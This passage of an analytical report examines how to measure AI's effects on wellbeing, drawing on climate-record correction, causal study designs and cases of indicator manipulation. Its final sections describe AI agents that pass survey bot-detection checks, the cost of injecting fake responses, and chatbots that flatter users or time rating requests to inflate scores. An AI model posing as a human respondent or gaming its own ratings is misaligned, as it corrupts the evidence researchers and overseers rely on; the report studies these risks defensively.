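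The reference network also revealed an error that the algorithm had not removed. Even after correction, maximum temperatures rose more slowly at the old stations than at the reference stations. The gap was widespread, and Hausfather and colleagues suggest that the instruments may be responsible, since most old stations lack the fans that draw air past the reference thermometers. If so, comparing old stations with one another could not have revealed the error, because most of them shared it.

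### A small survey that never changes

This suggests that an indicator of AI's effects needs a reference survey. Interviewers could visit 2,000 people a year at randomly chosen addresses and ask the same questions in the same order, starting with the ladder. Face-to-face interviews are too expensive for every survey, but a small face-to-face survey could be used to check many cheaper records. Analysts should not also use it to correct those records, because agreement between the survey and the corrected records would then be weak evidence that the corrections were right.

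Suppose the main indicator uses 20,000 answers a year and single answers have a standard deviation of 2. With simple random samples, the gap between the two surveys has a standard error of

√(2²/2,000 + 2²/20,000) = 0.047 rungs

Comparing two years would reliably detect a change in the gap only if it were at least about 0.19. Fitting a line through ten annual gaps would detect a steady drift totalling about 0.13, and a line through twenty would detect one of about 0.10. The survey therefore becomes more useful the longer it stays the same, and redesigning it early would waste much of the money already spent on it.

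A reference survey would be less reliable than a reference thermometer, because people may become less willing to open the door to an interviewer and the words in the questions may change their meaning. The organisers should record response rates and try especially hard each year to reach a random group of those who did not respond. A reference survey also cannot correct data from the years before it began. But the European Social Survey is moving away from interviewers, and any country that kept a small face-to-face sample after 2027 would have a reference survey that continues a long record.

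### Rules for publishing the series

The indicator's publisher should keep the raw data permanently and publish the uncorrected series next to the corrected one. NOAA does this, so anyone can see how much its corrections matter. If privacy laws or platform rules prevent the publisher from releasing individual answers and posts, it could release daily totals and let outside researchers examine the originals under supervision.

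The publisher should number every version and keep it available. O'Neill could study NOAA's revisions over ten years only because he had saved the files himself, and users of an official indicator should not have to depend on someone having saved old versions. In a number such as 3.2.5, the 3 could stand for the method, the 2 for the set of corrections and the 5 for the latest month's data. The publisher should re-estimate the corrections on a fixed date each year, so that figures for 2024 do not change every time new data arrive.

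Each revision needs a note that gives the old figure, the new figure and the reason for the change. Gallup's revision of its 2008 ladder average is a reasonable model, since Gallup explained which questions had caused the error and how it had tested the correction. If a revision changes the direction of a trend, the note should also show how much each correction contributed to that change.

The code should be public so that outsiders can test and improve it, although openness can make an indicator easier to game. Chan and colleagues, for example, rewrote the pairwise algorithm in another programming language, confirmed that its results were consistent with the original's, and then looked for weaknesses. When they added the same breaks to simulations from 17 climate models, the typical trend error ranged from 0.15 to 0.39 °C per century and tended to be larger where autocorrelation was stronger.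 Their revised versions, which allow for autocorrelation, recovered trends more accurately.

Public code is not always usable. Guijarro and colleagues tested an older version of the pairwise algorithm because newer ones would not compile or stopped with errors. Each release should therefore include the complete software environment and a small dataset with the expected results. Before the method changes, an outside group should rebuild the series from the raw data, and the publisher should delay the release until it can explain any difference.

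## Separating the effect of AI from everything else

A corrected indicator may show that wellbeing has fallen, but not why. Climatologists call these two problems detection and attribution. *Regularized Fingerprinting with Linearly Optimal Weight Matrix in Detection and Attribution* (2025) defines detection as demonstrating a statistically significant change, without necessarily identifying the cause. Attribution estimates how much each cause contributed.

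For attitudes towards AI, timing alone can be fairly good evidence of the cause. According to the Social Science Research Council's *The Ipsos AI Monitor 2026*, a survey of 32 countries recorded a sudden shift in attitudes between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared, and little change since. Pew's 14-point jump in concern came at about the same time. It is hard to think of anything else that would have changed so many people's views of AI so quickly. Changes in wellbeing have many more possible causes. Inflation, war and the end of pandemic restrictions also affected people's lives in 2022 and 2023, so the timing of a change in wellbeing is weak evidence that AI caused it.

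### How climatologists identify a cause

In the 1990s the physicist Klaus Hasselmann and his collaborators developed a method called optimal fingerprinting. It assumes that the observed change is a sum of the effects of several causes:

y = β₁·x₁ + β₂·x₂ + … + noise

Here y is the observed change at many places or times. Each x is a fingerprint, the pattern of change that climate models predict for one cause, such as greenhouse gases. Analysts estimate the scaling factors β by regression. A β of 1 means the effect was as large as the models predicted, and a β of 0.5 means it was half as large.

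Climatologists estimate the size of the noise from control runs, which are simulations in which nothing outside the climate system changes. They count a cause as detected if the 95% range for its β excludes 0. According to *Theoretical tools for understanding the climate crisis from Hasselmann's program and beyond* (2023), attribution also requires the range to include 1. *Uncertainties in the attribution of greenhouse gas warming* (2016) adds a check that what the regression leaves unexplained looks like natural variability.

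For example, greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it, while a brighter sun would warm both.

| Invented temperature change, °C | Lower atmosphere | Stratosphere |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted for greenhouse gases | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Predicted for a brighter sun | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Observed | +1.0 | −0.7 |

An analyst who measured only the lower atmosphere could not separate the two causes, because both would warm it by the same amount. With measurements from both layers, the only solution is a β of 0.8 for greenhouse gases and 0.2 for the sun. If natural variability has a standard deviation of 0.2 °C in each layer, the 95% ranges are about 0.5 to 1.1 for greenhouse gases and −0.2 to 0.6 for the sun. The analyst can therefore attribute warming to greenhouse gases but cannot detect an effect of the sun.

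This method supports the finding that human activity caused more than half of recent warming, as *Adaptable Fingerprinting with Nonlinear Shrinkage for Climate Change Detection and Attribution* (2026) explains. But it depends on climate models, which often simulate too much or too little natural variability. When Li and Li (2026) allowed for this in *Fingerprint Analysis for Climate Change Detection and Attribution*, they reached different conclusions for several regions.

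### What is missing for society

To do the same for AI, analysts would need a prediction of how much it should change life evaluation in each age group, occupation and country. Researchers don't even agree on the direction of the effect. In February 2025, Barrington-Leigh, Frijters and colleagues asked 26 wellbeing researchers whether advances in AI since 2000 had improved human wellbeing overall (*Artificial intelligence and wellbeing*, 2025). Seventeen neither agreed nor disagreed, five disagreed and four agreed. Analysts could instead base the prediction on the observed changes in life evaluation, but it would then match those changes whatever had caused them.

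Other causes may also affect groups in a pattern similar to AI's. Remote work, for instance, affects many of the same office jobs. If the predicted patterns for AI and remote work had a correlation of 0.95 across groups, the standard error of each β would be 3.2 times as large as if the patterns were uncorrelated.

Researchers also lack a long baseline without AI. Climatologists can simulate many centuries without human influence, but Gallup's ladder series has only about 16 years before ChatGPT, and these include a financial crisis and a pandemic. An analyst can still run placebo tests by pretending that AI arrived in, say, 2012 and checking whether the method finds an effect. But 16 years contain only four separate four-year periods, too few to show how often a large difference arises by chance.

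Most researchers therefore compare people whom AI has reached with people whom it hasn't.

### Effects that reach everyone

Such comparisons miss any effect that users and non-users share. AI could make jobs harder to find for people who have never used it, or change the news that everyone reads. In the invented country below, 60% of adults use AI. Using it raises a person's life evaluation by 0.05 rungs of the ladder, while its effects on jobs and news lower everyone's by 0.20.

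| Invented average ladder score | Users | Non-users | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| With AI | 6.85 | 6.80 | 6.83 |

AI lowered the national average by 0.17 rungs, but a researcher who saw that users are 0.05 rungs happier than non-users might conclude that AI raised the average by 60% of that gap, or 0.03. Even a perfect randomized trial of chatbot use would give the wrong answer here, because both groups would live in a country that AI had changed.

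*AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) uses survey answers from 5,742 Finnish employees in 2023. Among those who used AI at work, 15.5% feared that technology would replace them, compared with 13.0% of non-users in workplaces that used AI and 5.4% of employees in workplaces without it. Comparing users only with colleagues who don't use AI would therefore miss most of the gap between users and employees in workplaces without AI. These are raw figures, though, and workplaces with AI differ from others in many ways.

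### Comparing jobs

One common design compares occupations. Researchers rate how exposed each occupation is to AI, then compare changes in wellbeing:

effect = (change among exposed workers) − (change among other workers)

Difference-in-differences compares how wellbeing changed in groups more and less exposed to AI, assuming it would have changed equally in both without AI. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), a study of the returns to education and experience, shows how to set up the comparison. It uses a 2021 index of exposure, combines occupations using 2018 employment figures, and compares the most and least exposed quarters before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Because the index was fixed before the release, ChatGPT's effects can't change who counts as exposed. But the index measures only how far a job's required abilities overlap with what AI can do, not whether workers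 use AI or whether it helps or replaces them.

The main risk is that exposed jobs differ from other jobs in ways besides their exposure to AI. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) compared 754 American occupations and found that those more exposed to AI scored lower on a combined measure of poor working conditions. Much of this relationship reflected the jobs' physical demands and other characteristics, and after adjusting for these it was no longer statistically significant for one of the two exposure measures. A rise in interest rates or a return to the office after 2022 could therefore affect exposed workers more than others, and the result would look like an effect of AI.

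Results also depend on how researchers measure exposure to AI. Giuntella, König and Stella used a long-running German household panel to follow workers from 2000 to 2020. In their 2023 version, a discussion paper from the labour economics institute IZA, they classified workers by their first occupation and found that exposed workers became less satisfied with their lives and jobs after 2015, relative to others. Their 2025 version, *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers*, reports no significant average effect on wellbeing or mental health when exposure is measured by occupation, but small negative effects on life and job satisfaction when workers report their own exposure.

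Neither version estimates the average effect on the population. The study covers only workers, and an equal effect on exposed and unexposed workers would cancel out. It also ends two years before ChatGPT's release, so it is useful for an indicator mainly as a test of the method.

### Staggered launches and bans

If a technology reaches some places before others for reasons unrelated to wellbeing, researchers can compare the places that have it with those that don't yet. Facebook could be studied this way because it opened to American colleges one after another. ChatGPT is harder to study this way because it opened in most countries at once. Some later features reached one country first, such as the connection to medical records that OpenAI offered to Americans in July 2026, but a single feature probably has a much smaller effect than chatbots as a whole.

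Companies also adopt AI at different times, but they choose when, and a firm that is doing well may buy AI and raise pay in the same year. Early adopters can be a poor comparison for later ones. If wellbeing at early firms is still falling by 0.02 rungs a year because of AI, and wellbeing at a late firm falls by 0.02 rungs in its first year with AI, the comparison shows no effect.

Researchers can also estimate AI's effects by studying what happens when a ban takes it away. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023, and several researchers compared Italian programmers with programmers in other countries. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated that productivity immediately fell by 8.7%. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found no significant effect on overall output, although the effect differed by experience. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring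 Digital Technology* (2023) found a large but brief fall in output, which ended as Italians found ways around the block.

Such workarounds make the estimated effect too small. If losing ChatGPT lowers output by 9% and a third of users keep their access, the measured fall is 6%. For wellbeing, the greater problem is that a ban or an outage is too short. Gallup interviews about 1,000 people per country per year, so few if any of its interviews would fall within a given four weeks. Losing a familiar tool for a month may also annoy people in a way that never having had it would not.

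### Comparing users and following them over time

Surveys that compare AI users and non-users at one point in time have produced conflicting results on wellbeing. *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress* found that employed Americans who used AI for more tasks were more satisfied with their lives. Satisfaction was 0.10 standard deviations higher for each additional standard deviation of AI use, and adjusting for occupation and remote work barely changed this. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, using data on more than 8,000 employees in the European Union, found a weak association in the opposite direction, although its measure of AI exposure included automated tracking and algorithmic allocation of work.

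In Finland, Bryson and colleagues found that people who used AI at work scored 0.134 points higher on a five-point scale of job satisfaction than people in workplaces without it. After controlling for occupation, education, health and other characteristics, the difference fell to 0.053, with a 95% range of about −0.04 to 0.14. Even if using AI caused a 0.14-point increase, it would have raised average job satisfaction by little more than 0.01 points, because only 9% of employees used AI themselves. AI users were still more engaged in their work after adjustment.

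Panels can do better by comparing each person with their earlier self, which removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as temperament. But this isolates the effect of AI only if nothing else changes when someone starts using it. That is doubtful for companion chatbots, because people may turn to them when they become lonely.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) tests whether social chatbot use predicts later loneliness, and whether loneliness predicts later chatbot use. The study surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times in a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. When it measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, more social chatbot use predicted more loneliness later.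 When it used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict later connection. Repeated surveys give better evidence than a single survey because they show which change came first, but a third cause, such as a break-up, could still lead first to chatbot use and then to loneliness.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use at the start had no significant direct association with later wellbeing. The reported link was indirect, through later use. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and people who used chatbots heavily at the second survey had lower wellbeing and spent less time with others. But later use and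 later wellbeing were measured in the same survey, so the results can't show which came first. Because 63% of the original participants were missing from the second survey, the study also provides only weak evidence about Character.AI users in general, and almost none about a national average.

### Randomized trials

Random assignment removes the bias that arises when people choose for themselves whether to use AI. In one of the first large trials, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

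Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but so did time spent with other people. No group went without a chatbot, so the season or something else could have caused either change. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) makes the same point. Differences between the randomized groups are better evidence. After adjusting for time spent, people using either of the two voices were slightly less lonely than those using text, and personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones. All these differences were tiny, with coefficients of 0.04 or less on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4.

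The trial's best-known finding, that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day. The trial suggests that switching people between text and voice at that level of use would hardly change a population's average loneliness. It can't show what would happen without a chatbot.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to answering that in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

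Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations in the 14-day group compared with the one-day group (p = 0.028). The 14-day group also met others in person more often. There was no significant effect on emotions or wider measures of wellbeing.

Several things weaken this result. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who complied with the 14-day break earned $80, compared with about $6 for the one-day break. Before the final survey, 14% of the 14-day group dropped out, compared with 26% of the one-day group, although adjusting for this gave similar results. Two weeks after the break, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, no smaller than before, but among participants who shared their records, ChatGPT use no longer differed significantly between the groups. If using AI had caused the loneliness, one might expect the loneliness to return when people resumed using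 it. The break may have started lasting habits, or people who had given up AI may have felt they should report a benefit.

The lack of a statistically significant effect on wellbeing is also compatible with an effect in either direction. In the follow-up survey, the estimated effect on general wellbeing was 0.065 standard deviations (p = 0.320), which implies a 95% range from about −0.06 to 0.19. If the same range applied to the life-evaluation ladder, with its assumed standard deviation of 2 rungs, giving up AI could have lowered scores by up to 0.13 rungs or raised them by up to 0.39.

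If 40% of adults use AI as much as these participants and would respond in the same way, taking AI away from them would lower the national average for loneliness by 0.04 standard deviations. The true figure could be larger, because if everyone gave up AI at once, more people would be looking for someone to talk to. It could also be smaller, because the trial left out the people who value AI most, those unwilling to give it up for $40 a week.

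Other trials show that the effect depends on what people would otherwise be doing. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness for a while, and more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did. In another study, texting a chatbot every day helped less than texting a randomly assigned person. AI could therefore help someone who would have spent the evening alone and harm someone who would have called a friend, so a national average depends on how many people are in each position.

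The effect also depends on the chatbot's design. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that people randomly assigned to a flattering chatbot became less satisfied with their interactions with other people than those assigned to another version. When 500 people tried unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. If companies design chatbots around what users prefer, a trial from 2026 may be a poor guide to the effect of chatbots in 2030. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user and measured depression, anxiety, wellbeing and loneliness after a month. Zhao and colleagues cite it as another study that found little change in wellbeing.

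Trials with new users will also become harder to run as fewer people remain who have never used AI. Zhao and colleagues expect researchers to rely more on asking existing users to stop.

### What people believe AI does to them

Asking people how AI has affected them would be much cheaper. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) asked workers how generative AI had changed their satisfaction at work. To answer correctly, a worker would have to know how satisfied they would be without it, which nobody can observe. Small effects are especially hard to notice. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 42% of the comments from people who had given up AI for two weeks described little or no change in their social lives, although the group as a whole had become more sociable.

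People's answers also differ depending on whether they are thinking of themselves or of society. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports on a poll of 1,505 American adults that Elon University conducted in May 2026. In the poll, 69% expected AI to weaken bonds between people, but among chatbot users, 18% said AI had improved their own social skills and only 9% said it had worsened them. Both views could be right if the harm is still to come or mostly affects other people, and both could be wrong. The poll can't settle this because it measures beliefs about AI's effects rather than the effects themselves.

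Gallup found a similar distinction when it tested questions for its 2026 international study on 48 people in four countries. According to Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, a British participant was not very worried personally but worried about jobs, especially for people starting their careers. Participants also mostly took "AI" to mean chatbots, so their answers may leave out the effects of other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose what appears in a news feed.

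*Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that, in the first results, positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of 37 countries, all except the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Gallup's Pablo Diego-Rosell said that people's wider worries and stress may partly explain these results (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). If so, low wellbeing may cause negative views of AI, and an analyst who read the answers as reports of AI's effects would reverse cause and effect. Frequent AI users also trust it more and worry about it less, but Diego-Rosell says we can't tell from the data which causes which.

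Analysts can use these questions to decide what to test, such as whether AI affects young people's job prospects, but shouldn't use them to decide how much of a change in wellbeing to attribute to AI.

### When one break equals twelve years

Suppose AI lowers a country's average ladder score by 0.05 rungs a year. If each survey collects 1,000 answers and the average also has ordinary yearly fluctuations with a standard deviation of 0.1 rungs, nine annual surveys would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the trend. This assumes that the questionnaire never changes and that the fluctuations are unrelated from year to year.

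An uncorrected break of 0.6 rungs, like the one from Gallup's political questions, would equal twelve years of this effect. If it occurred halfway through a twenty-year series, it would add a false trend of about 0.045 rungs a year to a fitted straight line. A downward break would make AI's effect look almost twice as large, and an upward one would nearly hide it. Correcting the break would still leave some error. If the right correction could be anything from 0.3 to 0.6 rungs and the analyst used 0.45, the trend could be wrong by 0.011 rungs a year, more than a fifth of the assumed effect.

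Comparing groups within one survey can remove the effect of a change in method. If a new questionnaire lowers everyone's answers by 0.6, the difference between exposed and unexposed workers stays the same. This works only if both groups react equally. If a switch to web forms lowered office workers' answers by 0.1 more than other people's, the comparison would show a false effect as large as two years of the assumed effect. The Finnish survey moved from face-to-face interviews to web forms between 2018 and 2023. Bryson and colleagues report that 7.9% of employees feared being replaced by technology in 2018 and 7.8% in 2023, but the switch could have hidden a real change.

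A randomized trial avoids most of this problem because both groups answer the same questions in the same way at the same time. However, it needs many participants to detect small effects. Zhao and colleagues planned their trial to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, which would be 0.6 rungs on the ladder, as large as Gallup's break. As with annual surveys, detecting a difference of 0.05 rungs would take about 25,000 people in each group. Adjusting for ladder scores from before the trial would roughly halve that number if those scores had a correlation of 0.7 with later ones.

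An indicator's publisher could pay for a trial of about 1,000 people per group every year, with the same instructions and the ladder as the main outcome. Five years of trials combined could detect an effect of about 0.11 rungs without the adjustment, if the effect stayed the same. The publisher could then report the effect of personal use separately from differences between exposed and unexposed jobs, and leave the rest of any national change unattributed. The rest would include any effect of AI that reaches everyone equally, as well as the effects of all other causes.

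## Protecting the indicator from gaming

AI companies, governments and campaigners would all prefer certain results from an indicator of AI's effects, and some of them could influence the figures. A town that grows up around a weather station can distort the temperature record, but that distortion is accidental. Deliberate errors are harder to remove than accidental ones because they tend to push in one direction and appear where nobody is checking.

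Under Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, the more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart that statistical relationships tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), a repost of his own account, central banks had targeted whichever measure of the money supply had the most stable past relationship with incomes and hence inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, seemingly worst for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart meant his remark as a joke, but it became famous in a later version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." He adds that authorities want to show that they have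 met their targets, so they may overlook manipulation by the people they supervise.

Someone who wants a better figure can alter the data or the method, change their behaviour to raise the score without improving what it measures, or quote a different indicator. ISRF's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It* recounts how English hospitals changed their behaviour to meet a government target of four hours for emergency patients. They brought in extra staff and cancelled operations elsewhere during the measurement period, and kept some patients waiting in ambulances until they could see them within four hours. Quoting a different indicator is easier still. In 2026 an AI company could accurately have cited the HarrisX poll in which 56% of voters viewed AI favourably, and its critics the Pew survey in which 9% were more excited than concerned.

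### How China regained seven places

The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked 190 countries by how easy it was to run a business there, using 41 indicators and about 490,000 data points a year. According to Verdict, a business news site, David Cameron, Narendra Modi and Vladimir Putin set national targets based on the ranking, and the World Bank made some loans conditional on improvements in the ranking.

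In October 2017 the final draft of the World Bank's *Doing Business 2018* ranked China 85th, down from 78th a year earlier. The Bank was negotiating a capital increase with China and other members at the time. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), a report by lawyers the Bank had hired, describes how aides to the Bank's president asked, after staff had approved the draft for printing, where China would rank if its data included Hong Kong. It would have ranked 70th, but the Bank's leaders rejected this option for political reasons. Staff then considered using the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's scores instead of a weighted average, but the same rule would have raised other countries too. They finally looked for data points that were open to reasonable dispute and changed three of them. This raised China's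 score by nearly one point, enough to return it to 78th place.

Machen and colleagues attributed the changes to pressure from aides to the Bank's president and from Kristalina Georgieva, then its chief executive. They found no evidence that the president directly ordered improper changes, and did not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct. Niepelt's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* quotes a statement in which Georgieva disagrees "fundamentally" with the findings about her role.

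Staff had tried to change the method before they changed the data. It is harder to change one country's score through the method than through a disputed data point, because a method applies to every country. But two years later, a manager introduced a new way of scoring investor protection early, after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. The Bank later judged the new method technically sound, and the manager maintained that it made the report more accurate. The timing was improper because the team normally consulted countries first and introduced such changes in a later report. In the same edition, staff changed Saudi Arabia's data so that the country would overtake Jordan as the most improved.

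The World Bank's internal audit, *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), found that nine of the 15 team members interviewed had felt pressure to manipulate data, and eight said they had done so. Each figure was supposed to pass three layers of review, but five of the nine irregular changes passed all three. The reviewers worked under the managers who wanted the changes.

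An outside audit of late changes would have been simpler and worked better for the World Bank's Doing Business rankings. Over three editions, the team made 112 changes after circulating the draft within the Bank. Nine lacked a sufficiently documented reason, and staff later reported the same nine as irregular. An auditor could have read all 112, about 37 a year, and asked about those nine. Instead, staff who feared retaliation waited until June 2020 to report them, more than two and a half years after the changes to China's data. The Bank published corrected figures that December and ended the rankings in September 2021, as Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* reports.

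### Argentina's missing inflation

Argentina's government took direct control of the national statistical office in January 2007 and fired the people responsible for the consumer price index. Annual inflation had risen above 12% the year before. Cavallo (2021) also notes in *Real Time Inflation Measurement* that the government tried to identify the shops where the office collected prices.

Cavallo (2013) tested the official figures in *Online and official price indexes*. He used software to record every price on the website of a large supermarket in each of five Latin American countries. He combined the prices using the official weights for each type of product and compared the result with the matching part of the official index. The table shows average annual inflation between October 2007 and March 2011 in three of the countries.

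| Country | Online prices | Official index |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Venezuela | 27.4% | 29.4% |
| Argentina | 20.1% | 8.4% |

The averages also agreed closely in Brazil and Colombia. This comparison was essential because the online series began after the government's takeover, so nobody could check whether the two Argentine series had agreed before then. If online prices generally rose faster than other prices, the other countries should have shown a similar gap.

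Cavallo also tested explanations specific to Argentina. A second supermarket with richer customers gave a similar result, and so did an index of goods under government price controls. The price of a basket of 45 basic foods, matched to the one the government used to measure extreme poverty, rose by 91% online and 31% officially. Based on the online prices, 6.7% of Argentines were in extreme poverty in early 2011, compared with 2.5% officially.

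Checking the correlation between the official and online inflation rates would not have revealed the problem. The two rose and fell together about as closely in Argentina as in Chile, because Argentina's official figures followed real inflation at a fraction of its size. The official rate was close to one third of the online rate. Cavallo suspects that someone changed the final totals, which would involve far fewer people than changing thousands of prices.

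Another clue came from the government's own GDP deflator, which measures prices across the whole economy. It had moved closely with the consumer price index from 1994 to 2006, but after the takeover it rose much faster than the index. Few people follow the deflator, so the government had little political reason to hold it down, and a low deflator would have made reported economic growth implausibly high.

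Independent price indices were also cheap. Ramírez Muñoz de Toro, Uriarte and colleagues built another from online prices and put its cost at a thousandth of the traditional method's (*Measuring inflation in Argentina*, 2019). Wellbeing is harder to check this way because it isn't listed online as prices are. An independent survey of comparable quality would cost about as much as the official one, so its funding needs to be in place before anyone suspects manipulation.

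### Fake respondents

AI makes it much easier to fake survey respondents. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that answered surveys coherently and passed his checks for inattentive or artificial respondents. His result does not show how often this happens in practice.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, measured how often respondents on seven platforms behaved like AI. They first tried 12 tests on 211 people who answered in person. Some tests wrongly flagged many of them, and the researchers kept the five that worked best. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of these five, while commercial AI agents with simple instructions always failed.

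| Source of respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| In person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| MTurk (through CloudResearch) | 41.0% |

Prolific's rate was not significantly different from that of people tested in person. This is reassuring for Jones's daily survey of support for AI, which recruits on Prolific, but one sample of 200 people cannot show that the platform is reliable in other years. Some of those who failed on any platform may have been real people who looked up answers or pasted in text.

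Researchers disagree about whether AI respondents are already a serious problem. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood's work and its follow-ups overstate the danger. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Two Prolific employees also co-wrote the more reassuring study that Retraction Watch describes, though an outside specialist called that study rigorous. The low rate that Zhang and colleagues found on Prolific supports Rothschild and colleagues' view of that platform, but the rate on MTurk shows that it does not hold there.

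People also cheat without AI agents. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a worldwide trade in which people share ways into paid surveys and sell each other accounts. Others may answer as themselves with a chatbot's help. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question, though some may have had innocent reasons.

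Even a small share of fakes can distort a result. If p is the true share giving an answer, f is the share of responses that are fake and q is the share of fakes giving that answer, then

observed share = (1 − f)·p + f·q

Suppose that 9% of people are more excited than concerned about AI, as in Pew's latest survey, and that 5% of responses are fake and all choose "more excited". The observed share would be 0.95 × 9% + 5%, or 13.6%. That would look like a larger change in excitement than any Pew has recorded since 2023. If tests removed 90% of the fake responses and 2.4% of the real ones, the observed share would fall to 9.5%.

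Fake respondents can bias a wellbeing score even if nobody intends them to. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* cites evidence that language models give more socially desirable answers when they infer that someone is evaluating them. If 5% of respondents were fakes who all answered 9 on the Cantril ladder, a true average of 7.0 would become 7.1. This 0.1-point increase is as large as two years of the AI effect assumed in the previous section.

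In one test by Zhang and colleagues, an expert who knew all of their checks built an agent that escaped detection every time. The researchers were not very worried, because the agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1. That loss would deter people who fill in surveys for money, but not someone who wants to change the result. Submitting 250 fake responses to a survey of 5,000 would cost about $1,300 after subtracting the payments earned. Obtaining 250 accounts that pass the platform's identity checks would probably be the harder part.

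An index of online posts has no list of respondents to protect. Suppose a million posts from 100,000 people have an average mood score of 0.10, and a campaign adds 20,000 cheerful posts with an average of 0.80. The index rises to 0.114. If the campaign used only 200 accounts, averaging each account's posts first would reduce the index to 0.101, but a campaign with 20,000 accounts could easily get around this adjustment. A campaign can also be timed for the week before a vote on regulation, for example, whereas AI-written text spreads gradually. A text index is therefore safer if it follows a fixed group of users whose identities the analysts have checked.

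### Chatbots built to score well

A company could also raise a wellbeing score by changing its product. The amandango proposed in *AI Wellbeing Dashboard* is meant to encourage this. After each conversation with a chatbot, users would report how it had made them feel, whether they felt more able to make their own choices, and whether they had achieved what they wanted. A public dashboard would then rank products by these answers, in the hope that AI companies would compete on wellbeing instead of the time users spend on their products.

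The aim is sensible, since companies already optimize for engagement, which may be a worse target. Using several measures also makes it harder to succeed by improving only one. But the same person gives all the answers at the end of the same conversation, so a chatbot that flatters people could improve every measure at once. The proposal describes following people for years as ideal but uses immediate reports because they are easier to collect.

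| Invented chatbot | Average rating after a conversation | Effect on the ladder after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.2 | +0.02 |
| Flattering | 7.9 | −0.10 |

In this hypothetical example, the dashboard would rank the flattering chatbot first. The experiments with flattering chatbots described in the previous section give some support for this result.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of goal-directed systems, lists four ways in which optimizing a measure can go wrong:

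- Regressional: the measure is only partly related to the goal, so the highest scores are partly luck. If real differences between chatbots account for a fifth of the variance in their ratings, one rated a full point above average is probably only about 0.2 points better.
- Causal: the measure and the goal are correlated, but raising one does not raise the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a model trained for a high score may learn to write longer answers that are no better.
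- Extremal: optimization leads to cases where the old relationship no longer holds. Ratings might track wellbeing among ordinary chatbots but not among those designed to get the highest possible rating.
- Adversarial: someone, or the AI system itself, deliberately manipulates the measure. For example, a chatbot might learn to ask for a rating only when the user seems pleased.

Optimizing a measure can be useless or even harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed. Harm is more likely if very large gaps are not especially rare. This is a concern for chatbots because a few design tricks might raise ratings enormously without improving users' lives.

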